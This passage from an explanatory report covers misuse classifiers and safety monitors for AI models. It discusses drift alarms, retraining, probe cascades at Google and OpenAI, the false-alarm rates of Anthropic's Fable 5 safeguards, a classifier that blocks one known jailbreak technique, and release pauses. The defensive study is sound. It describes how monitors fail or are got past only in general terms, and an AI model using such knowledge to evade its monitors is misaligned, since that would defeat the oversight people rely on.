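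When a drift alarm goes off, Xie suggests recalibration, human review, a fallback system or suspending the affected feature. If the cause is new harmless traffic, the operator can often respond by resetting the threshold on recent data. A new kind of attack usually requires retraining, because resetting the threshold won't restore recall without adding many false alarms.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model's biology monitor blocked almost all biology questions, and the software sent them to a less capable model. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut these fallbacks by about 85% in tests. A higher threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but it would have let through more of the dangerous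 requests.

A retrained monitor can also be worse than the old one by chance. When Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points, choosing the probe that did best on validation data instead of the middling one reduced test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The developer should therefore test every retrained version again and run it in shadow mode alongside the current one. Some of the test data should be new each time, because a monitor that developers repeatedly adjust to pass the same tests may improve only on those tests.

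### Deployment in late 2026

Probes and cascades are now in commercial use. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google uses to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a two-stage system at OpenAI in 2025, in which a fast classifier detects conversations on sensitive topics, such as biology, and passes them to one that uses more compute.

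Anthropic has accepted many more false alarms because its models have become more capable. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the new safeguards cover far more topics. A false alarm also disrupts the user less, since another model answers instead.

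Anthropic calls the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. By July, it had redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it provides little evidence about new ones.

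Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is better at hacking. Even so, its safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's at launch, which suggests that the classifiers had improved. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale.

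Monitors now affect who can use a model and when. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the classifiers still fell short of what Anthropic thinks stronger models need, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). In the same piece, Amodei proposes laws requiring testing and audits of frontier models.

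The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, although Johnson treats them as one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the training delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.
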